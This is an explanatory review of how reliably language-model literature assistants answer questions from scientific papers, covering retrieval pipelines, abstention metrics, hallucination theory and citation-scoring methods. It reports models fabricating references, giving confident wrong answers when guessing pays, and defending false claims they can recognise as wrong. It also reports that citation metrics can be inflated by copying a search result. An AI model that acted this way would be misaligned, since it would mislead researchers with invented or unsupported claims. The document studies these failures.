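# How reliable language models are at answering questions from the scientific literature

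## What a literature assistant does and how its answers are scored

A language model is a program that answers a question by generating one word after another. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which also gives it a good deal of factual knowledge. A literature assistant uses such a model to answer researchers' questions from scientific papers. It returns a short answer or a longer summary, usually with references to the papers it is based on.

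The simplest way to use a language model is to ask it a question without supplying documents, so that it answers from memory. This works badly for details that only one paper contains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a statistical reason. In a simplified setting, a model that has only been trained to predict the next word will state falsehoods about a class of facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times. A percentage reported in only one paper is more like a birthday. Later training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

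Researchers call such errors hallucinations, but they use the word for two faults. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws on a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors, which involve the documents or instructions the user supplied.

The usual remedy is to fetch relevant passages first and give them to the model to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model to an index of Wikipedia passages, each stored with a numerical code reflecting its meaning, and a second trained network chose which passages to use. The combined system wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model without retrieved passages.

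### From question to cited answer

*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) and partner institutes, describes the Librarian, a literature assistant, in enough detail to trace how it answers a question. The Librarian is built on Europe PMC, a free search engine with 40.7 million abstracts and 11.9 million full-text articles in the life sciences.

A language model first rewrites the user's question as up to seven searches, because papers use different names for the same thing. For example, one author writes TP53, the gene, and another writes p53, the protein. Europe PMC then returns up to 50 records for each search, for a total of up to 350 before the program removes duplicates. If a paper's full text is available, the program splits it into paragraphs and discards the reference list. Otherwise it has only the abstract.

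The assistant ranks text in two passes. The first uses BM25, an old formula that takes little compute. It scores a paragraph by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare ones, and the assistant keeps up to sixteen paragraphs per paper. In the second pass, a language model reads these paragraphs as a list of labelled sentences and returns only the labels of the relevant ones, best first. The program then looks up those sentences, so the evidence keeps the paper's exact wording.

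Another model call then generates the answer from this evidence. When the output is a cited summary, the model receives each paper with a number and writes that number after the statement the paper is meant to support. The model generates the number as it does any other word, so this step doesn't guarantee that the number is correct. EMBL warns the model in its instructions that a wrong citation is worse than a missing one.

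The search can miss the paper, the ranking can drop the one relevant paragraph, and the model can misread or ignore what it receives. If the Librarian's filters reject every candidate, it passes on the unfiltered pool instead of an empty list, so the answering model may receive papers unrelated to the question.

### True, grounded and correctly cited

Suppose a trial of an invented drug, tarovel, lowered blood pressure by 8 units. Three papers mention the trial. The trial report gives the result as 8, a later review misprints it as 18, and a protocol paper describes the design without giving a result. A user asks how far tarovel lowered blood pressure. Which parts of the assistant's response are right depends on which papers the search supplied and which one the model cites.

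| Papers supplied | Answer and citation | True | Grounded | Correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report | 8, citing the trial report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trial report, protocol | 8, citing the protocol | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protocol | 8, citing the trial report from memory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protocol | 8, citing the protocol | Yes | No | No |
| Review | 18, citing the review | No | Yes | Yes |
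| Review, protocol | 18, citing the protocol | No | Yes | No |
| Protocol | 18, citing the review from memory | No | No | Yes |
| Protocol | 12, citing the protocol | No | No | No |

An answer is true if it matches the facts, grounded if the supplied documents support it, and correctly cited if the work it cites supports it. It can have any combination of these properties, or none of them.

True but ungrounded answers are common. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, put 199 questions about biology papers to Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, without supplying any documents. It answered about 77 correctly, but none of those answers was grounded because it had no text to draw on. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), on answering specialist questions in modern Greek, scores faithfulness to the supplied text separately from correctness, because a correctness score doesn't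 show whether an answer came from that text or from the model's training.

The opposite case, a statement that is grounded but false, arises when the source is wrong, as with the misprinted review. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also includes misinterpreted sources in this category, which seems a poor fit. If a model misreads a passage, the passage does not support the model's statement, so the statement is ungrounded as well as false.

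Citations can mislead even when the answer is right. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) describes the problem as acute in long answers, which can't be scored by simply comparing them with a reference answer. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a model may produce an answer from memory and then add a citation that looks plausible. That paper calls a citation faithful only if the cited document influenced the words of the answer, which is a stricter test than whether the document supports the claim. In the tarovel example, a model could be given the trial report, recall the figure 8 from training instead, and cite the report. The report would support the answer, but the citation would not be faithful because the model didn't use the report to produce it.

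### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Most tests of literature assistants use questions with known answers, so each response is scored as right, wrong or declined. Declining, or abstention, means the system gives no answer because it finds the evidence insufficient. R, W and D are the numbers of right, wrong and declined responses, and N is their total.

- Coverage = (R + W) / N, the share of questions that the system answers.
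- Precision = R / (R + W), the share of its answers that are right.
- Accuracy = R / N, the share of all questions that it answers correctly. This equals precision times coverage.
- Abstention rate = D / N, which is 1 minus coverage.

Precision is undefined for a system that declines every question, because the formula would divide by zero. It differs from citation precision, which measures how well statements match their references.

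The EMBL team reported these figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 91 questions from LitQA2, a set of 199 narrow biology questions whose answers are in the full text of a paper but not in its abstract. The team kept only the questions whose source paper Europe PMC could provide in full. LitQA2 is a multiple-choice test, but the team withheld the options, so the model had to produce each answer itself. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, made the same change in the successor to LitQA2 and called multiple choice a concession to easier grading.

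GPT-5.4 answered under three conditions: from memory, with web search, and with evidence from the Librarian. An automatic judge, the older model GPT-4o, compared each response with the reference answer and recorded whether it was right and whether it committed to an answer. The judge did not receive the passages that the search had found, so the scores measure whether an answer was true but not whether it was grounded in those passages.

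| Evidence | Answered | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 91 | 16 | 75 | 0 | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 84 | 64 | 20 | 7 | 92.3% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| Librarian | 86 | 71 | 15 | 4 | 95.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |

The paper gives percentages, from which we can calculate the counts. With web search, 64 right answers out of 84 gives a precision of 76.2%, and 64 out of all 91 questions gives an accuracy of 70.3%. The Librarian's percentages fit 90 scored questions instead of 91, because 71 out of 90 is 78.9% and no whole number out of 91 gives that figure.

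Search greatly improved the results. Answering from memory, the model never declined a question and was wrong 75 times. The gap between the two search runs was much smaller. The Librarian run had seven more right answers than the web search run, and a score near 75% on 91 questions has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The choice of questions may also have helped the Librarian, since Europe PMC could supply every source paper. Still, the Librarian run had fewer wrong answers as well as more right ones, so it leads however heavily errors are penalized relative to declined questions.

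### Why precision needs coverage beside it

If the web-search agent had withheld the 14 answers it was least sure of, and 10 of these were wrong, it would have given 70 answers, 60 of them right. Its precision would have risen from 76.2% to 85.7%, above the Librarian's 82.6%, even though it would have answered 11 fewer questions correctly than the Librarian did. If it had given only the 20 answers it was most sure of and got 19 right, its precision would have been 95% and its accuracy 21%. A system can therefore raise its precision without finding any more correct answers, as long as the answers it withholds are right less often than its answers as a whole.

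In their simple-retrieval runs, Fischer and colleagues pasted the five best-matching documents into the prompt and asked for an answer in one go. With the documents, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's precision rose from 45.9% to 50.0%, but its accuracy fell from 33.7% to 12.6% because it declined three questions in four. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, reached a precision of 80% in the same set-up but answered only 20 of the 199 questions correctly. In 162 cases it stopped without producing a final message, and precision excludes those cases.

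It is sometimes worth answering fewer questions to get a higher share of them right. On a set of multiple-choice questions about biological databases, the Librarian's evidence raised GPT-4o's precision from 42.8% to 53.8% and cut its coverage from 46.7% to 32.9%. Per hundred questions, right answers fell from 20 to about 18 and wrong ones from about 27 to 15. The comparison is slightly inexact because the figures with the Librarian come from the public part of the question set. Someone who planned to act on the answers without checking them would probably prefer GPT-4o with the Librarian.

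Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer about half the questions.

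Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, argue that no single score is enough to tell which of two systems is better at knowing when to decline. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has higher precision and the second has far higher accuracy, but the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They therefore propose comparing error rates at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. Testers can do this when a system attaches a confidence score to each answer, by moving the cut-off until the two coverages match.

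The number of wrong answers matters to users separately from the number of right ones. Nothing in the web-search responses distinguishes the 20 wrong answers from the 64 right ones, so a user would have to check all 84 to find them. When an assistant declines a question, the user has to search for the answer, whereas a wrong answer can go straight into a manuscript. A score can reflect this difference by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. With a penalty of 3, the EMBL web-search run scores 64 − 60 = 4 points and the Librarian run scores 71 − 45 = 26. With a penalty of 9, both score well below the zero that an assistant would get by declining every question.

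That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.4, because its instructions did not mention a penalty. They told it to decline only if no retrieved evidence addressed the question at all, and to give its best specific answer even when the evidence was weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. This is still necessary when the model can search because, as the paper points out, a test that gives no credit for declining rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer.

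Europe PMC held every source paper for the 91 EMBL questions, so those questions could not test how the agent behaves when the answer is missing from the literature it can search. Fischer and colleagues tested this by asking 50 questions twice, once with the source papers in the collection and once after removing them, with internet access switched off. Of the questions their system had answered correctly with the papers present, it declined about nine in ten when running on either Qwen model and eight in ten on gpt-oss-20b, and it answered the rest.

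## 2022 to 2023: models answering from memory invent references

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Meta withdrew the public demonstration within days, after users showed that the model produced confident scientific text with false content, including invented papers credited to real scientists. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month. It also answered from memory and invented references, but it stayed online and millions of people used it.

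Some users took a model's references at face value. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented legal cases that they believed were real. In medicine, *Large language models and the perils of their hallucinations* (Azamfirei, Kudchadkar and Fackler, 2023) is a letter to a journal about an earlier paper that had printed ChatGPT's summary of three studies. The summary was believable but completely fabricated. ChatGPT's training text ended in September 2021 and it had no internet access, so it could not have drawn on any study from 2023.

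### Counting the fabricated references

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) collected six early studies, which together checked 732 references and found that ChatGPT had fabricated 51% of them. Most of the studies were small, and the fabrication rate ranged from 17% in one medical study to 94% in a study of 18 geography references.

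For their own, larger study, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April 2023 to write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the original purpose of Stonehenge. They requested about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources per review. The 84 reviews contained 636 references, each of which they looked for in Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if they found a work that matched or nearly matched its title and authors, even if the year or journal was wrong.

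| Type of work | GPT-3.5: fabricated (references checked) | GPT-4: fabricated (references checked) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% (222) | 18% (414) |
| Articles | 73% (128) | 18% (255) |
| Books | 23% (78) | 8% (126) |
| Book chapters | 70% (10) | 70% (23) |
| Websites | 50% (6) | 10% (10) |

GPT-4 fabricated a much smaller share of its references, but it gave almost twice as many per review, so the average review still had nearly two fabricated ones, compared with three for GPT-3.5. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a wrong date, page number or other detail. Overall, about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references and three-fifths of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

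Walters and Wilder chose easy topics, typical of first-year university essays, and avoided specialized science, where a model would have seen less text about each paper. Their figures probably understate how often the same models would have given a researcher faulty references.

### Why a reference is easy to invent

A reference has a rigid format, with authors and a year followed by a title, journal, volume and page numbers. This pattern appears millions of times in a model's training data. Common parts, such as the names of journals and prolific authors, also appear many times, but the particular combination that identifies one paper appears rarely. A model can therefore easily generate something that looks like a reference, but it has little information for filling in the details.

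The errors fit this account. Walters and Wilder found that only 2% of the fabricated articles named a journal that doesn't exist. Every reference, real or fabricated, followed American Psychological Association style apart from small slips such as capital letters in titles. Among GPT-3.5's references to real works, 6% had a wrong title, but 34% of the articles and chapters had a wrong volume, issue or page number. A model can partly reconstruct a title from the paper's topic, but it can't infer these numbers from the paper's content.

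Word prediction alone can produce correct references, because a model trained on hundreds of copies of the same reference will predict each word of it correctly. This would also explain why ChatGPT did better with books than with chapters, since other texts presumably mention a book far more often than any one chapter in it. Walters and Wilder argued instead that if ChatGPT only predicted words, all its references should be wrong, so perhaps it also identifies references and copies them exactly.

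### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala turned this intuition about rare facts into a theorem about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur about that often in natural text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration, because a badly calibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

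Consider facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Some of the facts in any fresh batch of text will be new, meaning that they were absent from the training text. Statisticians can estimate how many without seeing the fresh batch: by a method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the share of new facts is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much of its total probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the result, with n training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

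hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Suppose the training text has a million documents, 20% of the facts appear once, and there are ten million possible falsehoods for every fact. The last term is then 0.7% and the one before it is negligible, so a perfectly calibrated model would state falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time.

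The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training text has no errors and that the model writes without a prompt. Without these simplifications, the model would probably do worse. A more questionable assumption is regularity, which requires that, given the training text, each unseen statement is about as likely to be true as any other. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, describes a weaker version of this assumption, taken from the original work, that lets these probabilities differ from their average by up to a fixed factor. Even this version doesn't fit references well, because a model can learn that cardiologists seldom write about Stonehenge, which makes some unseen references far less likely to be real than others.

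Kalai and Vempala did not think their theorem explained invented references. Authors want people to read their papers, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, a university web page and several indexes. If most references appear more than once in the training text, the theorem gives no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggested that the cause was limited capacity, because a model has to store many other kinds of information besides titles and may not keep every title intact. The theorem therefore does not support the popular explanation that models invent references because each paper appeared once or never in their training text.

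### From judging statements to writing them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues gave a more general argument in 2025. It compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can be made to take this test. If there are E possible errors, the rule is to read the model's verdict as "valid" when it gives a statement a probability above 1/E, and as "error" otherwise. Then, with V as the number of valid statements,

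error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training text.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of failing the test. If the model passes an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/E, so it will write it at least that often. If the model rejects valid statements, it has given each of them a probability of 1/E or less, even though they occur in the training text. In a calibrated model, the total probability of all the statements it rejects still matches their share of the training text. The valid ones can account for at most V/E of probability, so errors must make up the rest.

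In the case of birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. For people who are missing from the training text, a model can do no better on the test than a coin flip, which is wrong 50% of the time. The bound doubles that error rate to about 100%, so any birthdays the model states for these people will almost always be wrong.

The earlier theorem about facts seen once follows as a special case. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that receive prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know" as a valid answer. They also showed that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about the share of facts seen once, so the minimum for that setting can't be much higher.

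The new bound covers references because it applies whatever the reason a model fails the test, including a lack of capacity. But it predicts a rate of fabrication only if someone first measures how well the model tells real references from fake ones. The paper also gives a small example from May 2025, in which three popular models without web search were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

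### Objections to the theory

Several writers had concluded that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Later training often makes models less calibrated. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before such training and less so afterwards.

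A different objection is that models sometimes state things they can recognize as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with further false claims. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Gaps in knowledge can't explain these errors, which the models made while justifying an answer they had already given. Kalai and Vempala consider such findings compatible with their theory, since even an ideal predictor of text would generate falsehoods it could recognize. Their theorem sets a minimum rate of hallucination and doesn't rule out other causes.

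The theory explains less about the errors that matter most for a literature assistant that has been given documents. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a text it has been given, because a program could compare the output with the text and filter out the mistakes. The 2025 bound applies to models with search, but it shows only the general point that a model that misjudges which statements are true will also write false ones.

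### How grading rewards guessing

Training after the text-prediction stage is supposed to remove these errors, and the 2025 paper also offers an explanation for why they persist. Most tests score accuracy, so declining earns no more than a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model can expect its highest score if it never declines. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. Developers choose between training methods partly by these scores, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

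Their remedy, as noted earlier, is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They set it at t/(1−t), where t is a confidence threshold. A model with a probability p of being right then expects p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at the 75% threshold as 2, a slip for 3.)

The same algebra applies to a whole test. A system's total is above zero exactly when its precision is greater than t. Applied to the EMBL team's 91 questions, the rule gives these totals:

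| Threshold t | Penalty | Memory only | Web search | Librarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 64 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −59 | 44 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −209 | 4 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −659 | −116 | −64 |

Web search scores just above zero at the 75% threshold because its precision was 76.2%. Answering from memory scores worse than declining every question, even at the 50% threshold.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating the penalty for errors changes which methods look good. They tested a simple check on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, with no penalty mentioned, the check reduced both errors and accuracy, so anyone ranking methods by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated how errors would be scored,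 the check improved every model's score at every penalty. When the stated penalty was zero, the model had no reason to decline, so it picked the better of its two answers instead.

All four models declined more questions as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but still too few. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They overestimated how often they were right.

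The experiment supports the claim about incentives, since a method that reduces errors scores worse on ordinary accuracy. It does not establish how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from such scoring, because nobody trained two otherwise identical models under the two scoring systems and compared them. The threshold is also a matter of choice, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on the user and the task. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that grading is fair even with an arbitrary threshold if the model is given it in advance.

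### Answering from memory since 2025

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did not clearly improve on GPT-4's record. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had it write six literature reviews in June 2025, two on each of three mental disorders. It fabricated 35 of its 176 references, or 19.9%. Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained errors, most often in the DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a paper online. In total, 56% of the references were fabricated or contained errors, although the study's abstract gives the figure as nearly two-thirds.

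GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references, but 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. A reader who checked only that the link opened would have accepted these references.

GPT-4o fabricated more references on less well-known subjects. For major depression, which has a huge literature, it fabricated 4 of 68 references (6%), compared with 17 of 60 (28%) for binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 (29%) for body dysmorphic disorder. Narrower questions could also raise the rate. In the review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, 11 of the 24 references were fabricated (46%). This pattern is what we would expect if models recall papers less reliably when they have seen them only a few times. The cause could be the rarity of the papers or the limited capacity that Kalai and Vempala proposed, and these results can't separate the two because both would affect obscure papers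 most. The study also had only one review per question and did not report whether web search was off. On other tasks, in the tests of OpenScholar, a later literature assistant, the same model fabricated 78 to 90% of its references.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested a newer model by asking for references on topics from the guidelines of American orthopaedic surgeons. ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%, and fewer than half were correct in every detail. An earlier study using one of these guidelines found that the smaller ChatGPT-4o mini fabricated 7.9%. The version of ChatGPT-5 tested was the standard one, which can search the web, so its fabrication rate may be higher when it answers from memory alone.

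*ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more clearly, by giving eight downloadable models 90 research-level mathematics problems each, most of them unsolved, with no internet access. This produced 720 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. One language model picked out every mention of a paper, book or website in the traces, and a second searched the web to check whether the source existed. The second model judged 3,492 of the 19,864 mentions (17.6%) to be fake, and 54.0% of the traces contained at least one fake.

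Other papers have confused these two figures. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) cites the study as finding that almost 54% of references in mathematical writing are fabricated, about three times the actual share.

The eight models form four pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same developer:

| Older → newer model | Mentions per trace | Fakes per trace | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
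| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

The newer models produced five times as many fake references per trace, mainly because they mentioned sources much more often. Across the four pairs, the share of mentioned sources that were fake fell slightly, from about 19% to 17%. Son and colleagues suspect that training with search tools caused the increase. Developers reward models for supporting claims with sources they have found, and a model may keep citing sources when it cannot search. They present this as a hypothesis because the newer models also differ in size and training data.

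These figures may overstate how often models give invented references, because a model may leave a half-remembered title from its reasoning trace out of its final answer, and the automatic search could have missed some obscure but real works. The models tested were also open-weight models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, which trail the strongest commercial ones.

Models that can look papers up rarely invent references. Jeong gave agents access to biomedical databases while they worked on open research questions, and all but 0.7% of the 4,863 references they produced led to a real record.

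## 2020 to 2024: measuring whether a source supports a statement

Looking up a reference shows whether the cited work exists, but checking whether it supports a statement requires reading the work and comparing it with the statement. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers wrote rules for this comparison, measured how often people agreed when applying them, and built programs to automate the comparison. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but later evaluations still use the rules.

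### Claims and abstracts

SciFact, which Wadden, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (2020), contains 1,409 biomedical claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts to check them against. The claims come from sentences in which one paper cites another. Experts and life-science students rewrote every sentence as up to three short claims, each about a single finding, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Citing sentences normally agree with their sources, so hardly any of these claims would have been false. An expert therefore wrote negated versions of some claims, avoiding obvious words such as "not".

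A different annotator then read each claim beside the cited abstract and chose one of three labels: supports, refutes or not enough information. For the first two labels, the annotator also had to mark the sentences that justified the choice. This gave 556 supported claims, 337 refuted ones and 516 with too little information. Annotators labelled 232 claim-abstract pairs twice, and their agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

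The original citations for the 516 claims without evidence weren't necessarily wrong, because the evidence could be in the full text. Wadden and colleagues used only abstracts partly because agreement was just 21.7% in an earlier project where experts marked the relevant passages in whole papers.

A label in SciFact describes one claim and one abstract, and doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Wadden and colleagues think that would take a systematic review by a team of experts. When they ran their claim-checking program on claims about COVID-19, it found one abstract that supported using the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir and another that reported that it failed.

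The program searched for abstracts, picked out relevant sentences and then chose a label. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its findings that are right with the share of the evidence it finds, was 72.7 when it received the correct abstracts and 46.5 when it had to search for them. Some of its remaining errors came from missing background knowledge. For example, it failed to connect a claim about fruit flies with an abstract about *Drosophila*. Others came from confusing an increase with a decrease or misreading statistics.

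### The "according to" test

SciFact's claims make sense on their own, but a sentence in an assistant's answer often depends on what came before it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition that covers both. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage and s is the statement with its context filled in. If a user asks how much tarovel, the invented drug, lowered blood pressure and the assistant replies "by 8 units", then s is "tarovel lowered blood pressure by 8 units". The date also counts as context, because a statement like "he died over 15 years ago" can become true later.

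Raters apply the definition in two stages:

1. They see the answer and the preceding conversation, but not the source, and decide whether they can understand all the information in the answer. If they can't, the test ends there.
2. They see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of that information. One altered detail, misleading wording or a missing piece of context is enough to fail the whole answer.

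Rashkin and colleagues hid the source in the first stage because raters who could see it might use it to fill in gaps in an unclear answer. Five raters judged each example, and the majority decided.

To check the method, the paper compared models that had received the relevant document with models that had not. When fine-tuned models had the document, about 88% of the answers that raters could understand were attributable, compared with 22 to 25% when they didn't. Pairs of raters agreed on 88 to 92% of attribution judgments, depending on the task. Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 conversational answers and 50 news summaries as experts. The raters agreed with them less often, on 78% of the answers and 86% of the summaries. The experts were usually stricter. For example, they rejected an answer about John Mayer because the source passage gave his name only as "mayer".

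Such ratings are slow. Even trained raters took an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer and over four minutes for a summary. They could also skip any source that required expert knowledge to understand, which would exclude much of the scientific literature. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) needed such knowledge for *ACL-Verbatim*, in which they annotated 100 pairs of queries and passages by hand, marking the text in language-processing papers that answered each search query. They are researchers in that field, but they accept that one could argue that only a parsing specialist can reliably judge results for a query about parsing algorithms.

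### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the comparison. Their test, ALCE, has 3,000 general-knowledge questions, and the systems under test must answer them from Wikipedia or web pages with a citation for each sentence. A separate model called TRUE reads the cited passages and a sentence from the answer, and outputs 1 if the passages entail the sentence, meaning that a reader would accept it as following from them. Otherwise it outputs 0. ALCE turns these outputs into two scores:

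- **Citation recall.** A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, entail it. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision.** A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence and the sentence's other cited passages still entail it after the citation is removed. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

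Suppose an assistant writes three sentences about tarovel with four citations. The trial report gives the 8-unit result and lists headache and nausea as the most common side effects. The trial's registry entry gives the number of participants as 400. A review mentions headache but not nausea.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Score of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarovel lowered blood pressure by 8 units in a trial of 400 people. | Trial report, registry entry | 1 | Report 1, registry entry 1 |
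| Its most common side effects were headache and nausea. | Trial report, review | 1 | Report 1, review 0 |
| The effect lasted for a year. | None | 0 | None to score |

The first sentence needs both of its sources, because removing either one leaves part of it unsupported. The second needs only the trial report. The review counts as irrelevant under the rule, because it is not enough by itself and the sentence is still supported without it. Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/4, or 75%. The third sentence lowers recall but not precision. If the assistant had cited the review for that sentence too, recall would have stayed at 67% and precision would have dropped to 3/5, or 60%.

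A human rater following Gao and colleagues' instructions would have given this answer a citation precision of 100%, because the instructions tell raters to accept a citation that partly supports a fully supported sentence. TRUE outputs only yes or no, so it has no label for partial support. This is one reason ALCE matched human judgments better on recall (85.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70) than on precision (77.6%, with a kappa of 0.53). Human raters accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant.

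The choice of scoring rule can change the result a great deal. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored answers from GPT-3.5 at 39.5% citation precision under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under a revised one.

In ALCE's original tests, ChatGPT received five passages per question. Its citation recall was 73.6% on factual questions about Wikipedia topics and 51.1% on "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. When it answered the Reddit questions from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall fell to 15.5%, although the answers were more often correct. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) still used ALCE, and reported a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% for Llama-3.1-70B.

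Both scores are easy to inflate. Gao and colleagues showed that a program can score 99.4% on each by copying the top search result and citing it. The copied passage contained fewer of the expected answers than ChatGPT's own text and was unnaturally long, which is why ALCE also measures correctness and fluency. They also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. For the Wikipedia answers that people also rated, this raised recall by 8.6 points according to ALCE but by only 4.6 according to the raters. Developers who use an automatic judge to select or train models can therefore overestimate their progress.

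### Splitting an answer into facts

Under ALCE's rule, a long sentence with one wrong detail scores the same as a sentence that is entirely wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, avoided this by splitting text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of one answer is

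FActScore = number of atomic facts that the chosen source supports / number of atomic facts in the answer

and a system's score is the average over the requests it did not decline.

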